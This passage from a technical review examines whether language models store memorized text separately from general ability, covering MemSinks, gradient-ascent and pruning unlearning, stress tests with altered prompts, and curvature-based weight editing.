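Most of the causal evidence comes from texts that a small model learned within a few hours of extra training. Naturally memorized text might work differently, since the model may have been trained on it hundreds of times. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the dependency test on 50 naturally memorized sequences in Pythia 6.9B. Again, many tokens didn't depend on the prompt, and the remaining dependencies ran through middle layers. This suggests that the dependency results extend to naturally memorized text. The transplant experiments couldn't be repeated in the same way, because they require a matching model that was never trained on the text, and no such model exists for natural sequences in Pythia.

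A more recent result suggests that the difference could matter. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal states to distinguish memorized texts from versions with the same opening and a random ending. In Pythia-70M, it was right 77% of the time on memorized texts left out of the probe's training, against 45% for texts the model hadn't memorized. But it did not recognize secrets the researchers had injected by fine-tuning, and they conclude that natural and injected memorization leave distinct traces.

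This is a concern for the injection method, but probably not a serious one yet. The probe was trained on seven texts, and in a larger model the trace was strong for licenses and web boilerplate but absent for code, so the type of text may explain part of the failure. Rapid fine-tuning on a secret also differs from mixing occasional copies of a text into ordinary pre-training data. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction the probe reads, the model's log-probability on the memorized texts fell by less than 0.2 per token. So the trace doesn't produce the recitation, and the model could recite two texts in much the same way even if they differ in the trace.

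### Separating memorization during training

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested whether removing a memorized text harms the rest of the model. They trained models on 20,000 short children's stories that appeared once, plus 100 items that appeared 128 times each. In one version the repeated items were ordinary stories, and in the other they were stories with canaries (random strings of tokens) attached. They then used two methods to find the neurons most responsible for the repeated text, and switched those neurons off.

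With both methods, removing the ordinary stories damaged the model's predictions on new stories more than removing the canaries did. The difference was largest with integrated gradients, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output. It removed the canaries very effectively but the stories poorly. These results are better evidence for entanglement than the transplants, because they measure the damage that removal does. They also suggest that Huang and colleagues might have learned more by reporting $R$ separately for original and shuffled sequences, since pooling the two would hide whether random text has more of its own storage.

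Ghosal and colleagues also prove a theorem about why this happens in a simplified model with two linear layers. The model can memorize a text either by reusing the features it has for general text or by using separate ones. Under their assumptions, gradient flow (training with infinitely small steps) does not converge to the separate solution. Roughly, this is because training favors solutions with small weights, and reusing existing features allows smaller weights. The theorem shows that training itself can create a tendency toward entanglement, but it does not establish how large the overlap is in a real transformer.

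Ghosal and colleagues tried to fix this by reserving some neurons for repeated texts and letting those texts update no others. The model became worse at predicting new stories because its general neurons never learned from the repeated ones. Switching off the reserved neurons made its predictions even worse, and this additional harm grew as training went on, because the general neurons had adapted to having the reserved neurons active alongside them.

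Their alternative, called MemSinks, lets every text update a shared group of neurons. In the small experiment, this group made up 70% of the MLP neurons, and the remaining 30% formed a pool of "sinks". Each text has an identifier that activates the same roughly 30% of the sinks whenever that text appears. In the shared neurons, training on other texts keeps overwriting what is specific to one text, much like the forgetting that Eichin and colleagues found in Pythia. Each sink is active for fewer texts, so it keeps more of what it learned. Because the sinks are often off, the shared neurons can't come to rely on them. After training, one deletes the whole pool.

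With the pool deleted, the small model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them. Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text. Dropping the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, and the models still benefited from the repetition.

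Entanglement seems to be a common result of ordinary training, not an unavoidable property of language models. This claim is weaker than Huang and colleagues' but agrees with their pessimism about existing models. MemSinks is only a partial solution, because up to half of the gap remains and Ghosal and colleagues haven't tested whether a determined attacker could still extract the texts. The method also has to recognize repeated copies of a text during training. It tolerated identifiers that were wrong 10% of the time but worked much less well at 50%, and a web-scale corpus is full of near-duplicates that are hard to match.

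## Why unlearning can hide a text without removing it

Most existing models have no pool of sinks to delete, so removing a text from one means changing its trained weights. Huang and colleagues tested three published methods. They took 90 sequences that GPT-Neo 125M could reproduce verbatim, each with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation, and tried to stop the model from producing the continuation.

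### The three methods

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on a text, which makes the continuation less likely after its prompt. Huang and colleagues ran it for only 10 steps.

Sparse fine-tuning also ran for 10 steps. It is Stoehr and colleagues' method of adjusting only the 0.1% of weights with the highest gradients. To protect other text at the same time, they minimize

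$$J(\theta) = -L(x_{\text{mem}};\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0;\,x_{\text{other}})$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the memorized continuation, so minimizing $-L$ makes that continuation less likely. The $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term penalizes differences between the model's predictions on non-memorized text and those of the original model $\theta_0$.

Neuron pruning (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) switches off neurons in the MLPs instead of adjusting weights. It first runs 1,000 optimization steps to find the neurons that the recitation depends on, with a penalty that keeps the selection small. It then removes 0.1% of the neurons, which is about 37 in a model of this size.

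Pruning reduced accuracy on the targeted sequences by about 25 percentage points, but also on other memorized sequences by about 9. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) cites a finding by Chang and colleagues that removing the neurons behind one memorized text often affects others.

### Testing with altered prompts

All three methods work against one particular prompt. If they have removed the text, changing the prompt slightly shouldn't bring it back. Huang and colleagues designed two kinds of stress test based on their findings about how models recite memorized text.

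Many memorized tokens depend on recently generated words and not on the prompt, so unlearning might break the start of a recitation and leave the later steps intact. To check this, position perturbations start or end the prompt in a different place. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, they are

$$\{x_1 \dots x_{n+i} : 0 \le i \le t\}\ \cup\ \{x_{n-i} \dots x_n : t \le i < n\}$$

With $n = 50$ and $t = 20$, some prompts include up to 20 tokens of the continuation, and others keep only the last 21 to 50 tokens of the original prompt.

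Abstract features can also trigger a recitation, so a similar prompt might work as well as the original. Semantic perturbations replace one word, or one run of digits or characters, with something similar. ChatGPT supplied around 10 substitutes for each word.

One of the test sequences is the start of Shakespeare's first sonnet. After neuron pruning, the model no longer continues the poem when given the first three lines. It makes up a line and then repeats a saying about travel. But if the prompt continues to "Feed'st thy light's", the model finishes that line and recites the rest of the memorized passage exactly. This longer prompt includes more than two lines of the answer, which exceeds the stated limit of 20 tokens. A semantic change to the prompt adds none of the answer, yet when "thereby" is garbled into "thereThrough", the model recites the whole next line before it starts making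 up text.

A more striking example is a long hexadecimal code. After gradient ascent, the model scrambles the code when given the original prompt, but produces it perfectly when the prompt is missing its first few characters. The shorter prompt contains less information than the original, so it can't have supplied the code.

The table gives the average number of matching tokens, out of a possible 50, with the standard deviation:

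| Method | Original prompt | Best position prompt | Best semantic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 ± 18 | 35 ± 15 | 31 ± 21 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 ± 20 | 36 ± 16 | 34 ± 21 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 ± 4 | 14 ± 8 | 11 ± 10 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of sequences the model could reproduce in full rose from 22% to 56%. The 22% was measured on the prompt these methods were trained against, so they often failed even there.

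Neuron pruning was more robust, but pruned models often produced repetitive text when prompts were altered, so some of this robustness comes from damage to the model.

### Does the text really remain?

The argument that this unlearning is superficial has four steps:

1. If a text is gone from a model, the model should be no better at reciting it than a model that never saw it.
2. A model that never saw a long, distinctive text would almost never recite 50 tokens of it exactly.
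3. After unlearning, the model often does this when the prompt changes slightly.
4. So the weights still contain the text, and unlearning has mostly blocked one way of reaching it.

For a text like the hexadecimal code, one successful prompt is enough to show that the information remains, even if many others fail. This is also the right standard for judging protection against a determined attacker, who can try many prompts.

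The scores are much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary user would see the text. The stressed score takes the best result from about 1,000 altered prompts per sequence, while the original score comes from a single prompt. Suppose each altered prompt had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a full recitation. At least one would then succeed for $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, of the sequences. Real prompts aren't independent, but the example shows that the success rate per sequence can be high even when the rate per prompt is tiny.

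The position test also can't score lower than the original test, because it takes the best result from a set of prompts that includes the original one ($i = 0$ in the formula). An average rise is therefore informative only if it is large.

Some position prompts contain part of the continuation, and Huang and colleagues do not state whether those tokens count toward the match. If they do, they could explain much of the rise from 4 to 14 matching tokens for neuron pruning. The semantic prompts contain none of the continuation, and matches still lengthen by 7 to 12 tokens, so the semantic test is better evidence that the text remains, even though its scores are lower.

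The most important gap in the stress tests is the lack of a control model that never saw the texts. Huang and colleagues built such controls for their injection experiments, but the stress tests use GPT-Neo, which has none. Some test sequences are boilerplate, such as a notice about citing unpublished California court opinions, and a model could partly predict these from similar documents. Gradient ascent can push the probability of a continuation below what a model never trained on that text would assign. An altered prompt might then only restore normal prediction, which would look like hidden memorization.

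This matters because even retraining a model without a text doesn't always stop it from completing that text, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed with deleted passages. A better experiment would inject texts into a Pythia model, unlearn them, and give the same altered prompts to both the unlearned model and the control model. Any difference between their outputs would be a much cleaner measure of what unlearning left behind.

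The stress tests also don't show how the model stores the text. A dedicated store that several prompts can reach would give the same results as reconstruction from general features, because unlearning could block one path to the store and leave the others open. So the tests support the claim that the text remains, but they add little to the case for entanglement.

It is also hard to tell how general the failure is, because the experiment used one small model and one main setting for each method. More steps of gradient ascent, or training against altered prompts as well as the original, might have removed more of the text, but either could also have done more damage to the model.

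Huang and colleagues argue that removing memorized text lowers the model's quality, and the Stanford AI Lab post describes a trade-off between failing to remove the text and degrading the model. But for gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the evidence of damage comes from earlier papers, which found higher perplexity on other texts. The stress tests don't measure how much quality a model would have to lose before the altered prompts stopped eliciting the memorized text.

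### Editing by loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) present the strongest later challenge in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They worked with OLMo-2 7B, a much larger open model, and removed parts of its weights that few texts seem to use.

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized text, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change in the weights can stop the model from reciting the text correctly. But these directions differ from text to text, so each has low curvature when averaged over a lot of data. Directions that many texts share have higher average curvature. The method therefore keeps directions with high average curvature and deletes those with low average curvature.

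To estimate the average curvature for a weight matrix $W$, Merullo and colleagues run about 20 million tokens through the model. They record which patterns of activity enter the matrix and how sensitive the loss is to its output. From these they calculate input directions $v_j$ with strengths $\mu_j$, and output directions $u_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$. The estimated curvature of each pair is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edited matrix is

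$$W' = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \left(u_i^{\top} W v_j\right) u_i v_j^{\top}$$

where $S$ contains the pairs with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total. The researchers edited two of the MLP matrices in each of three layers. The calculation doesn't require a list of texts to remove, although they did use known memorized texts to choose the layers.

They compared this with BalancedSubnet, which does need such a list. It learns which individual MLP weights to switch off so that the loss rises on the listed texts and stays low on others. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) introduced the method and found it the best of 17 ways to reduce memorization, which makes it a strong baseline.

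| OLMo-2 7B | Unedited | Curvature editing | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recitation of held-out web text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Exact recitation of historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 0.675 | 0.447 | 0.610 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 0.780 | 0.648 | 0.766 |
| Trivia with a source supplied | 0.760 | 0.720 | 0.708 |

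Merullo and colleagues also ran a version of the position test. Altering the prompts roughly doubled the average match, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after curvature editing and from 4.6 to 9.8 after BalancedSubnet, so both methods leave some text that can still be recovered. But these matches are short compared with the 48-token continuations. In Huang and colleagues' test, gradient ascent left an average match of 35 tokens out of 50.

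This is good evidence that the failures on GPT-Neo don't fully carry over to better methods. It isn't a controlled comparison, because the models, texts and prompt lengths all differ, and Merullo and colleagues searched for good settings for both of their methods. They also didn't run the semantic test. There was again no comparison with a model that had never seen the texts, so some of the remaining matches may be ordinary prediction.

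Unlearning did substantial damage, raising perplexity by 20% with curvature editing and 24% with BalancedSubnet. Curvature editing also hurt arithmetic and factual recall, though logical reasoning stayed at 95–106% of its original level. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

These results suggest that recitation is more entangled with some abilities than with others. It seems fairly separable from logical reasoning and from answering questions with a source at hand, but much less so from arithmetic and factual recall. Damage to those two abilities would be a narrower problem than damage to language ability in general, but it would still matter to most users.

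After BalancedSubnet, the model still recites 60% of the quotations, which weren't on the list of texts to remove. If the goal is to stop all recitation, the method failed to generalize. The other 40% are a problem if the goal is to delete only particular texts, because the model should still be able to recite them. When BalancedSubnet does suppress a text, the 7B model often just repeats the word "measure", while curvature editing usually leads to a fluent alternative, such as moving the Dursleys' Privet Drive to London.

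Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed the memorized texts, and they expect that further training could bring them back. This concern is realistic, because Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) that later fine-tuning can restore book text that alignment training had suppressed.

### Less recitation without lower scores

Several 2026 studies reduced recitation with little or no measured harm to the models. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Pythia models on text the models had generated without a prompt, without specifying which texts to forget. The number of extractable sequences of ordinary text fell from about 184 to nearly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model, and from about 540 to 34 in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The number of extractable code sequences fell by only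 about half.

The larger model also improved on common-sense and science questions, by about 2.5 percentage points on one benchmark. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that capability and verbatim memorization can "cleanly decouple", disputing the claim that they are hard to separate. Their result is strong evidence against a version of entanglement in which reducing recitation always makes a model worse. But the Hubble experiments showed that models also forget texts when they train on other data, so the reduced recitation may be ordinary forgetting during training on a well-chosen dataset.

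The study doesn't show that the texts are gone, because it prompted the models only with the original 50-token openings and never altered them. The models did assign lower probabilities to the true continuations, so the change went beyond breaking a few exact matches. The four benchmarks didn't test arithmetic or ask for facts in free-form answers, the tasks where Merullo and colleagues found the greatest damage.

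Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, also kept the original prompts but varied how the model chose its next tokens. Their method changes what a few selected neurons add to the residual stream. They applied it to 634 continuations that OLMo-7B could closely reproduce, making at most five changes for each. They then generated 21 outputs per prompt, using greedy decoding, random sampling and beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once. In 24.45% of cases, at least one output still closely matched the text. The researchers say that they suppress the continuation and don't claim to remove the underlying information.

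Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off a little under 40% of the attention heads in two larger Pythia models, choosing heads that the models didn't need for predicting Wikipedia text. Of 20,000 sequences that each model could reproduce from a 32-token prompt, the 2.8-billion-parameter model could still reproduce 2,875 and the 6.9-billion-parameter model 3,500. Perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text fell slightly, but it more than doubled when they removed the same number of heads at random.

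They didn't try altered prompts either, and they call the method a mitigation, not unlearning, because the weights stay the same. Their measurements also suggest that pruning left some trace of the memorized texts. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, they measured the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens, which is larger when the model's prediction is more confident. On memorized text, pruning reduced the average gap from 8.79 to 3.60, which is enough to interrupt many exact recitations. But the gap on other text was only 1.86, so the pruned model's predictions were still unusually confident on memorized text.
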